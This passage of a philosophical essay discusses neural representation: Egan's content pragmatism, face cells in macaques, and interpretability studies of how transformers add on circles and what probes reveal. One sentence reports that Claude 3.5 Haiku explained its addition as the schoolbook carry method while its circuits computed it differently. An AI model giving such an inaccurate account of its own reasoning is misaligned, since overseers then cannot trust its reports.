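Shea answers that correlations can explain how an organism reliably produces an outcome, but not why the outcome counts as a success. If a laboratory frog snaps at dark pellets all day, the correlation between its internal state and small dark things explains why its stomach reliably fills with pellets. This is a failure because snapping persisted in frogs by bringing them food, and the correlation doesn't include that history. Shea says that content depends on the history, the correlations and the internal computation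 together, and that such a cluster of facts recurs in many systems that use representations.

Egan could add the history to her theory proper, as she did with facts about the normal environment. Her theory would then include everything in Shea's cluster without calling it content. But this wouldn't show that content is only a gloss. If content is the cluster, an explanation that cites the cluster also cites content. Similarly, physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and temperature still explains why the gas expands.

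The comparison is good only if there are reasons to identify content with this cluster and not another. Neander's facts about what the frog can detect are also objective, and they give a different answer. Shea prefers his own answer because it explains success and failure. Egan can reply that wanting to explain success, rather than how the mechanism tells one thing from another, is the sort of interest she had in mind. She seems right that something has to determine which question we are asking. But once we ask why snapping succeeds, the causal facts leave far fewer candidates than her account suggests, and "small dark moving thing" is a worse answer to that question.

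### Chang and Tsao's face cells

Heemskerk replies differently, accepting Egan's standards. She sets two conditions for content to belong in the theory proper. It must be *essential*, meaning that scientists sort states partly by their contents and that a change of content changes the system itself. It must also be *naturalistic*, meaning that some natural relation determines the content independently of the theorist's interests. Heemskerk argues that Le Chang and Doris Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition in macaque monkeys meets both conditions.

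Chang and Tsao began with images of 200 faces from an online database and marked landmarks on each by hand. They used principal components analysis, a method that finds the combinations of measurements that vary most across a set. They kept 25 dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture and hue. The first shape dimension, for example, combined changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They then generated new faces by computer, using random values for all 50 dimensions.

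The researchers showed these faces to monkeys and recorded from single cells in two regions of the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects. For each cell they calculated the average stimulus that made it fire, a list of fifty numbers called the cell's axis. A cell's response to a face was roughly the dot product of the face and the axis. To compute a dot product, we multiply each number in one list by the matching number in the other and add up the results.

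Suppose three numbers describe a face, two for shape and one for appearance, and a particular face is (2, −1, 3).

| Cell | Axis | Response to (2, −1, 3) | Response to (2, −1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shape cell | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second shape cell | (1, −1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Appearance cell | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | −2 |

The second face has the same shape as the first but a different skin texture, so only the appearance cell changes its response. We can recover the face's shape by combining the responses of the two shape cells, since half their sum is 2 and half their difference is −1, but no single cell identifies the face. On average, each real cell responded to about six of the fifty dimensions. Chang and Tsao reported that they could decode any human face from just 200 cells in the two regions. This result counted against the idea that each of these cells represents a particular individual.

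### Heemskerk's argument and Egan's likely answer

Cells in the region ML/MF mostly responded to shape, and cells in AM mostly to appearance. Chang and Tsao wrote that the basic difference was in "the axes being encoded" and not in the coding scheme, since both kinds of cell compute a dot product. Location doesn't separate them either, because each region contains some cells of both kinds. Heemskerk concludes that the researchers sort the cells by content.

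Egan could answer that the cells do compute different functions, because their axes differ. In the example, multiplying a face by (1, −1, 0) is a different operation from multiplying it by (0, 0, 1). Heemskerk anticipates this answer and says that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in an axis. They come from the cell's responses to features of faces, and if we didn't know which features, we would learn almost nothing about face recognition from the numbers.

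This is true, but Egan doesn't claim that the mathematics alone explains a capacity. Replying to other critics, Egan says that the relation between a vehicle and an experimental variable is an essential part of the theory. Chang and Tsao's shape dimensions are experimental variables, so the theory proper could tell the cells apart by stating that one cell's firing varies with the hairline and another's with skin texture.

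Heemskerk argues that correlation is not enough for content. Faces also correlate with hands, which play no part in recognizing faces. And researchers can often read more from neural activity than the brain can. He cites work by Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues, who found that only some of the information they could decode had a statistical relation to behaviour. Researchers who train probes on artificial networks face the same problem. Heemskerk therefore limits content to features that the system can detect and that later stages can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 for blue, but the cells that receive its signals treat every rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter could use that neuron's firing rate to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not.

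These limits improve on a list of correlations, and they come from the system rather than the theorist. But Egan could adopt them too, since her theory proper already includes the processes that operate on a vehicle, and what later cells can distinguish is a fact about those processes.

Heemskerk also has to show that a change of content changes the system. He counts a change as relevant if it affects how well the system performs the capacity or how it does so. He imagines that all faces became as flat as a mannequin's but each gave off its own sound, and that the shape cells somehow came to respond to the sounds. The monkey would then either be unable to recognize faces or recognize them by a different method, so the system would have changed.

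However, the example changes the causes of the cells' firing along with the content, so it can't show which of them makes the difference. In Egan's own cases, the mechanism stays the same, even when Twin Visua's states vary with shadows instead of edges. Heemskerk could say that this still counts as a change under his definition if the animal can no longer locate edges. But his definition then covers the animal's relation to its environment, and Egan would deny that changing that relation changes the system itself.

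The second condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Chang and Tsao's monkeys saw pictures of faces, not real people. A cell that responds to the width of a face in a picture might represent the width of a face, of a picture of a face or of a pattern on the retina. The signals inside the monkey may be the same in all three cases, so limits on what the system can detect and decode don't settle which one the cell represents. Heemskerk would call this indeterminacy harmless, since a content has to be only as precise as any other term in a testable theory. He is right when the aim is to predict how the cells fire, but the difference matters for deciding whether the monkey's visual system makes an error when it treats a picture as a face.

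He also concedes a point that helps Egan. Chang and Tsao define "shape" technically, as an arrangement of landmarks along measured dimensions, and he thinks only this technical content belongs to their theory. Because they never define "face", he accepts that describing the cells as representing faces is merely a gloss. But the study is about how monkeys recognize faces, so he is treating as gloss the content that connects the model to that capacity. The technical content he defends is close to what Egan would call a correlation with an experimental variable.

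It is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes faces the way Chang and Tsao did. They showed that such decoding was possible and inferred that the brain probably uses it. Heemskerk says that this needs further testing.

### Finding the vehicles

Chang and Tsao had to choose fifty dimensions of a face before they could find any cell's axis. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that neuroscience generally works this way, and that this is a problem for Egan, who is a realist about vehicles but not about their contents. They argue that nobody can find the vehicles without assigning contents first.

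A brain produces a huge number of signals, and nothing marks which ones are vehicles of content. Experimenters look for activity that correlates with a variable such as the onset of a cue, a stimulus feature or a movement. They provisionally take the activity to represent that variable and propose a computation that uses it. Further results may lead them to revise the content, the computation or the vehicle. For example, they might start with the firing rate of one cell and later decide that the vehicle is the timing of its impulses or the joint activity of a whole population. Scientists could not have built the resulting theory without attributing content, so Mace and Roskies call it a "verbal maneuver" to say that content lies outside the theory.

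Egan's reply relies on her distinction between a content and the experimental variables that help to determine it. She says that she and a realist disagree about whether these variables determine the content completely or the theorist's aims have to supply the rest, and she complains that Mace and Roskies don't address this question.

The face cells illustrate Egan's distinction. An experimenter can vary the height of the eyes in an image and record which cells change their firing. This identifies a vehicle (the cells) and a variable (eye height) without settling whether the cells represent the height of the eyes, the shape of the face or whose face it is. Mace and Roskies could respond that the experimenter chose to vary eye height, rather than the brightness of the room, because of a prior idea about what the cells represent. Egan can treat that idea as a guide to research that is not part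 of the resulting explanation.

Egan's reply is less complete when it is unclear what the vehicle is. If one research group treats single cells as the vehicles and another treats populations as the vehicles, both may find good correlations with the same variable. Which grouping matters depends on what the rest of the brain responds to, and partly on which capacity the researchers want to explain. Egan puts content in the gloss because of this kind of dependence on researchers' interests, so Mace and Roskies suspect that her position will collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles and contents or realism about both. Egan denies this and says she has independent arguments for each half of her view. To keep vehicles real, she needs facts about the brain's causal organization to settle which differences in activity matter. Neuroscientists can test this experimentally, but in most cases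 they have not yet done so.

### How researchers use the word "represents"

Heemskerk, Mace and Roskies all appeal to scientific practice. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to try to find out what scientists mean by "representation". They analysed responses from neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, after excluding some of the 736 people who completed the survey. Participants read about experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, mainly of faces. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The descriptions used the terms "represents", "is about", "identifies", "responds to", "processes" and "carries information about".

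A very large majority in each field agreed that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists judged whether a particular brain area represented faces, their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. They were more willing to say that the area responded to the faces, processed them or carried information about them.

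Favela and Machery varied the descriptions to see what would change the ratings.

| What the description varied or added | Effect on neuroscientists and psychologists |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Little difference |
| A response to faces only, or to houses too | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the response was only to faces; the evidence for neuroscientists was too weak to count |
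| Information that a wider network uses the response | No evidence of an effect on "represents" |
| One response to a house by an area that responds to faces | Both groups were unwilling to call it a misrepresentation |

The last result is awkward for the many philosophers who think that a state can represent something only if it could also misrepresent it. Favela and Machery suggest that researchers' concept of representation may be too imprecise to distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. They consider whether scientists should reform the concept or give it up.

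The survey gives Egan some support, because scientists seemed comfortable with the causal vocabulary of her theory proper and unsure about the vocabulary of her gloss. But the last description mentioned only a stray response in a brain area, not a person who mistook a house for a face. If error depends on a task, as Egan holds, the participants had little reason to see an error. The third result is harder to reconcile with the view of philosophers like Shea that what a system does with a state helps determine its content. It may show that scientists have a different concept, or only that a short description did not bring the relevant considerations to mind.

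Andrew Richmond (2023), in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, argues that the survey tested the wrong thing, because a concept can have a legitimate role in science even if it doesn't sort brain activity neatly into representations and everything else. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, he suggests that talk of representation helps scientists use one domain as a model of another. For example, historians of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, describe one of its pin-and-slot parts in terms of the moon's uneven motion. They can use this description to work out which equations to try on the device and which parts the terms should match, whether or not the device "really" represents the moon.

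Neuroscientists can use eye movements in the same way to understand the integrator. They know how position depends on velocity, so they can look for cells whose activity has the same pattern. Richmond's account explains why this is useful without assuming that either Egan or the realists are right. But it does not explain when a mismatch is an error in the brain. If the output cells' firing falls while the eyes should be holding still, we can't tell from the recordings alone whether integration was the wrong model or the circuit is damaged.

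## Reverse-engineered networks: a known algorithm before and after interpretation

Researchers who train a small artificial network know every weight and choose the task themselves, whereas those who study the eye-movement integrator can't see every connection between its cells and have to infer its task from the animal's behaviour. If researchers also recover the algorithm that the artificial network learned, we can ask what an interpretation would add.

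Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a network that performs modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1, the remainder when we divide 8 by 7. Their network added modulo 113 and was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models. Each number enters as a list of 113 digits, with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes between 3 and 5. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counts as its answer. After training on 30% of the possible pairs, it eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

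### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm with four steps.

1. The network turns each number *a* into two values, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). This places the numbers on a circle, with an angle *w* between each number and the next. The angle is 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* is called the frequency.
2. It combines the values for *a* and *b* according to two trigonometric identities: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
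3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
4. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the results.

We can follow these steps for 3 + 5 modulo 7. With *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4, the position of 1. The network works only with the cosines and sines of these angles, which are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The identities turn these into 0.62 and 0.78, the cosine and sine for 1. The last two steps give the following scores.

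| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Adding the second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its scores, and single-frequency formulas closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons in its middle layer. When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network's error rose sharply, but when they removed everything except the five frequencies, it fell by 70%.

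### Rotations or sums

We can describe this algorithm without mentioning numbers. Each input token selects a rotation, and the network composes the two rotations and gives the highest score to the output token whose rotation matches the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes the principle the network learned as rotating points on a circle. The process is addition only if we read both the input and output tokens as numbers. This reading plays the same bridging role as assigning numbers to wheel positions did for the adding machine.

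Other readings also fit. If we double every label modulo 7, the tokens we called 3, 5 and 1 become 6, 3 and 2. The network's answer is still right, because 6 + 3 is 9, which equals 2 modulo 7.

As with the three-wheel machine, we can read some of these adders as multipliers. For example, a network that adds modulo 6 multiplies modulo 7 if we read each token *n* as the remainder of 3ⁿ after division by 7.

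| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read as a number to add modulo 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Read as a number to multiply modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Given tokens 2 and 5, the network returns token 1. On the first reading, it adds 2 and 5 to get 7, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. On the second, it multiplies 2 and 5 to get 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and token 1 stands for 3.

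This correspondence also matters in practice. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives exact weights for a network that multiplies modulo a prime. The weights use similar cosines, but replace each input with its discrete logarithm, the power that produces it (in the table, the discrete logarithm of 6 is 3). *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the analysis of modular addition to a transformer trained on multiplication. Earlier researchers had reported that such networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. We would expect this if they listed the tokens in numerical order, since a wave that is regular in the logarithms looks irregular in that order. Choosing a good reading can therefore help researchers find a formal structure. Egan can accept this, because the structure is in the weights however anyone lists the tokens.

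The training history explains why the network composes rotations, since the network has its present weights because they produced correct sums. A philosopher like Shea might say that this history also determines the right reading, but it doesn't determine which number each token stands for. Training supplied only triples of tokens, such as 3, 5 and 1, and every correct sum remains correct after we double the labels. The tokens' meanings come from the people who made the data and intended the token "3" to mean 3.

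The same intention determines what counts as an error. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorized its training pairs and got most other pairs wrong for thousands of rounds of training. Those answers, like the output of the badly cut gear, were wrong only as sums. The researchers also tracked how well the network did when they kept only the five frequencies. This performance began to improve before the network got better at new pairs, so the rotations were forming while the network still seemed only to have memorized. The researchers could see this from a formal description, but they knew which frequencies to track because they had already worked out how the finished network added.

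### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each position takes from the others. Others had constant attention. Both kinds learned to place the numbers on circles and add without errors.

The networks with ordinary attention seemed to use the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*. Those with constant attention used another, called the *pizza*. The pizza takes the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from which pair of opposite "slices" contains the midpoint. The pizza needs only absolute values, which are easier for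 the network's ordinary layers to compute than the clock's multiplication of values that depend on the two inputs.

At each frequency, the pizza's score for an answer *c* is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are. Modulo 7 with one frequency, the right answer to four sums that all equal 1 gets these scores:

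| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The numbers 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices meet. A pizza network compensates by using several circles that put different pairs opposite each other. Zhong and colleagues found that one such network's accuracy was 32.8% when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

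To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues compared the network's scores with both formulas. After they isolated one circle in the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that a good fit isn't enough, because pizza formulas explain 81% of the variance in artificial data from a perfect clock, and clock formulas do equally well on data from a perfect pizza. But Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of inputs the same distance apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values indicate a pizza, the result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other network.

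As Egan's account would lead us to expect, reading the tokens as numbers justifies calling both the clock and the pizza ways of adding, but it doesn't show which one a network uses. Networks can also add in other ways. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' single-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, most of which the researchers left unexplained. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), networks that learn addition from scratch reliably develop circles if they have to produce the answer in several tokens. If the answer is a single token, whether circles appear depends on the training method.

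Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the contrast between clock and pizza. They grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole, including groups in two networks published by Zhong and colleagues. In both of those networks, the inputs to each group formed the same filled disc, as expected for the pizza. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the clock does not arise naturally. A network that received the two numbers' lists of values side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

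This evidence concerns an early stage of the process, and the two published networks still differed in how their final scores depended on the distance between the inputs. Whether they use one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how much detail an algorithm includes, as it did for adders with two and three voltages. Nanda and colleagues' formulas fit their network very well, but the formal account may be incomplete, because researchers still disagree about how such networks get from the two circles to the sum. Researchers have had a similar disagreement about networks trained to combine permutations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that one team found a generalization of the clock in these networks, while another team, using identical training conditions, found a different mechanism.

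### Days of the week and residues modulo 7

The days of the week have the same structure as the numbers modulo 7. If Monday is 1, Tuesday is 2 and so on, five days after Wednesday is Monday because 3 + 5 equals 1 modulo 7. We could read the tokens in our small example as days and lengths of time, and the network would do calendar arithmetic without any change to its weights. In Egan's terms, its states would keep their mathematical contents and get new cognitive contents. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a network that learned modular arithmetic in two made-up "languages", with separate tokens for the same numbers. The network relied on a few frequencies in each language, but this does not establish that the frequencies or the circuits were the same in both.

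Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models' hidden states for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. They then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?"

| Model | Days: correct out of 49 | Months: correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
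| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Llama and Mistral had only trivial accuracy on the same problems in plain modular notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". If we said only that these models compute addition modulo 7, we would wrongly predict that they succeed at both versions. We need to mention days to describe what the models can do, although Egan could describe the difference causally, by stating which tokens trigger the process that produces right answers.

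GPT-2 also arranges the days in a circle but can't answer the questions that require calculating with them, so the arrangement alone isn't evidence that a model calculates with it. In Llama and Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the state for one day to another day's place on the circle, and the answer changed to match. They also found that "very late on Monday" shifted the state towards Tuesday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

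*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this suggestion, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but the time of day shifted a state by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Moving a state along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train, while moving it off the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours. The researchers concluded that the circle consists of seven separate states. The model therefore doesn't use the content that the circle's shape suggested. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is a possible hidden state, but it doesn't represent midnight, just as a wheel stuck between 2 and 3 doesn't represent two and a half.

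### Addition in language models

The way language models add ordinary numbers suggests that they may find the month six months after August by some method other than rotating halfway around their circle of months. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered correctly 77% to 98% of the time. Each model placed the numbers on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and also along a line. The circle with period 10 gives a number's last digit, and the one with period 2 shows whether the number is even. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this structure a helix.

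In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly brings the helices for *a* and *b* together. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*. They note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated the corresponding step either. The helix also did worse than a general statistical summary of the hidden states on three of five other tasks, such as dividing by 5, so it may not include everything the models encode about numbers.

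*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another, which has a component that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, computes the sum's last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

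The component for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, because the volume numbers count from 1959. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This resembles Davies's example of one mechanism in a visual and an auditory system, except that here a single component has several uses within one network. Its mathematical content stays the same, and we describe its contribution as minutes or years, depending on the text. The researchers could not explain how the model detects that a list of references requires addition.

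In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a similar shared adder for months, days and hours. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The sum forms at layer 18, on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle of months doesn't appear at that position in the text until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never gave a month. The state also differed between sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September.

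Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in that layer, perform most of the addition. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Accuracy was still 86% when the layer's other neurons were removed instead.

Neither the cycle of months nor the circle in which the model stores them determined the algorithm, though they made rotation a reasonable guess. The circle still matters because it encodes which month the question is about. For the step at layer 18, the mathematical content is the more informative description, because calling the state a representation of February would hide the difference between 2 and 14.

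Interpreting the intermediate state also helps locate mistakes. When asked for the month twenty months after October, the model gives the wrong answer, but its hidden state often carries the correct sum, 30, since October is the tenth month. On the month questions the model got wrong, the researchers recovered the correct sum in 63% of their interventions. So the model often adds correctly and then fails to convert the sum into a month. Egan could describe the addition using mathematical content alone, but we have to read the final answer as a month to call it a mistake.

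*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that finding such a general adder gives us reason to trust the model on additions it hasn't seen, as long as the adder still controls the output. This seems right for the addition, but the answer to a calendar question also depends on converting 14 to February, which Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. On questions spanning no more than one full cycle, most of the model's errors occur when the answer has to wrap around to the start of the cycle, where this conversion matters most.

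## Decoding experiments: what it shows to read a property from hidden states

Feucht and colleagues could look for the number 14 in Llama's hidden states because they knew which sum the question required. When researchers know less about a network's algorithm, they often start by testing whether they can predict some property of the input from the hidden states, much as neuroscientists decode stimuli from brain activity. Researchers usually train a probe to make this prediction, and have done so for parts of speech, sentence structure and even whether a statement is true. But a network may not represent every property that we can read from its hidden states.

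### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a network has processed the beginning of a sentence, and we want to know whether its hidden state indicates that the subject is plural. We collect hidden states for many sentences, label each sentence's subject as singular or plural, and train a probe to predict the labels from the hidden states.

In a toy case, each hidden state has only two activations, *x* and *y*. Two training sentences with plural subjects give the states (1, 3) and (3, 5), and two with singular subjects give (3, 1) and (5, 3). Neither activation alone separates plural from singular subjects, since *x* = 3 and *y* = 3 each occur with both labels. But *y* − *x* is 2 for the plural subjects and −2 for the singular ones. A probe can learn to use this difference to compute the probability that the subject is plural, *p* = 1/(1 + exp(*x* − *y*)). This probe is *linear* because it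 adds up weighted activations before converting the total into a probability.

We then score the probe on sentences that were not in its training data. The loss for each sentence is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label.

| Start of sentence | Hidden state | *y* − *x* | Probability of plural | Correct label | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
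| The dogs near the gate | (2, 5) | 3 | 0.95 | plural | 0.07 |
| The key | (4, 2) | −2 | 0.12 | singular | 0.18 |
| The books | (4, 5) | 1 | 0.73 | plural | 0.45 |
| The man with the children | (2, 3) | 1 | 0.73 | singular | 1.89 |

The probe gets three of the four right, and its average loss is 0.65 bits. The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects this score to information theory. The information that hidden states *h* carry about a property *Z* is

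*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*),

where *H*(*Z*) is our uncertainty about the property before we see the hidden state and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is what remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. In the toy case we start with one bit of uncertainty, because half the subjects are plural. If the average loss stayed at 0.65 in a large sample, the hidden states would carry at least 0.35 bits of information about number.

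### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes three criteria, information, use and possible misrepresentation, and describes a test for each. She draws on theories of representation such as Shea's but doesn't offer the criteria as a complete theory, and she notes that they do little to explain what makes a content determinate.

Hidden states carry *information* about a property if we can train a probe that uses them to predict the property well for new inputs. Harding treats the whole pattern of hidden states across many inputs as the vehicle that carries this information. We can't tell what the state (2, 3) indicates from those two numbers alone, because that depends on how the state relates to the hidden states for other inputs.

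To test whether a network uses information about the subject's number, researchers change a hidden state so that probes become less certain whether the subject is plural, while probes for other properties still give the same predictions. If the network uses the information, it should get worse at matching the verb to the subject. For example, after "the man with the children", a network that had given "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% might now give each 50%. If it switched to "was" instead, the change would probably have affected something other than number.

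This test needs more than one probe because we don't know how the later layers extract information about a property like number, even though we know every multiplication they carry out. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the ways the later layers might extract it, and requires the change to reduce the certainty of every plausible probe's prediction.

The test for *misrepresentation* changes a state so that the probes' predictions move towards the correct label, again without affecting other properties. If the state misrepresented the input, the network's output should improve. Harding imagines a network that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the error arises because a hidden state represents "waltzes" as a verb, correcting that state should make the network more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

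A plain probe can pass only the test for information. It can suggest where to look for a misrepresentation, but the probe itself can also be wrong. The probe in the table classified "the man with the children" as plural. If the network continues the sentence with "is", the hidden state probably represented the subject as singular and the probe misclassified it.

### How much of the work the probe does

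Even the test for information needs controls. Harding notes that hidden states typically preserve most of what is in the input, so a flexible enough probe may learn to do a task that the network doesn't do. The output wheel with twenty-five stops raised the same problem. If a hidden state only records two numbers, a flexible probe could learn to add them, and we might wrongly conclude that the network had computed the sum.

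In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a way to measure how well a probe can memorize. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. The tags followed no pattern, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's tag.

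On the real parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy and a probe with an extra layer reached 97.3%. On the arbitrary tags, the linear probe reached about 71% and the two-layer probe about 93%. The two-layer probe's success with parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because it did almost as well with labels that ELMo could not have learned.

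Harding uses such controls to decide which probes are plausible stand-ins for the later layers. If the later layers don't work by memorizing arbitrary labels, we should disregard probes that can memorize them. She also suggests preferring linear probes and the smallest probe that works, though she allows exceptions to both rules. These constraints help with Egan's demand that an interpretation be "fairly direct", which Egan could not define precisely. On Harding's approach, an interpretation should require no more decoding than the rest of the system could plausibly do. Directness then depends partly on the system, but it is still hard to judge because the later layers of most networks are not linear and researchers have to guess what those layers can extract.

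Larger networks also allow more accidental matches. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses the claim that the hidden states of different networks become more similar as the networks grow, because they all approximate one underlying reality. Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that the number of possible spurious correlations also grows with network size. When they controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some similarities at a more local level remained.

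### Othello: black and white, mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of sixty-four squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in Othello games. Its input was the sequence of squares played, with no board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million artificial games, about 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

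The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer of the network. Probes with an extra layer of their own had error rates as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a network with random weights, so the low error rate depended on what the network had learned and not just on the probe.

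Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the disc labels from black and white to "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it was) and "theirs" (belonging to the opponent). With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

A simplified network with two activations shows why the labels matter. Let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Let *u* be 1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the player to move, and −1 if it belongs to the opponent.

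| Turn | *t* | Owner of the disc | *u* | *t* × *u* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | mine | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | 1 | theirs | −1 | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | mine | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | theirs | −1 | 1 | black |

A linear probe can read "mine" or "theirs" directly from *u*. It can't find the colour, because that requires multiplying *t* by *u*, and a linear probe only adds up weighted activations. If we plot the four states, the two black cases are at opposite corners of a square and the two white cases are at the other corners, so no straight line separates them. A probe with an extra layer can learn the multiplication.

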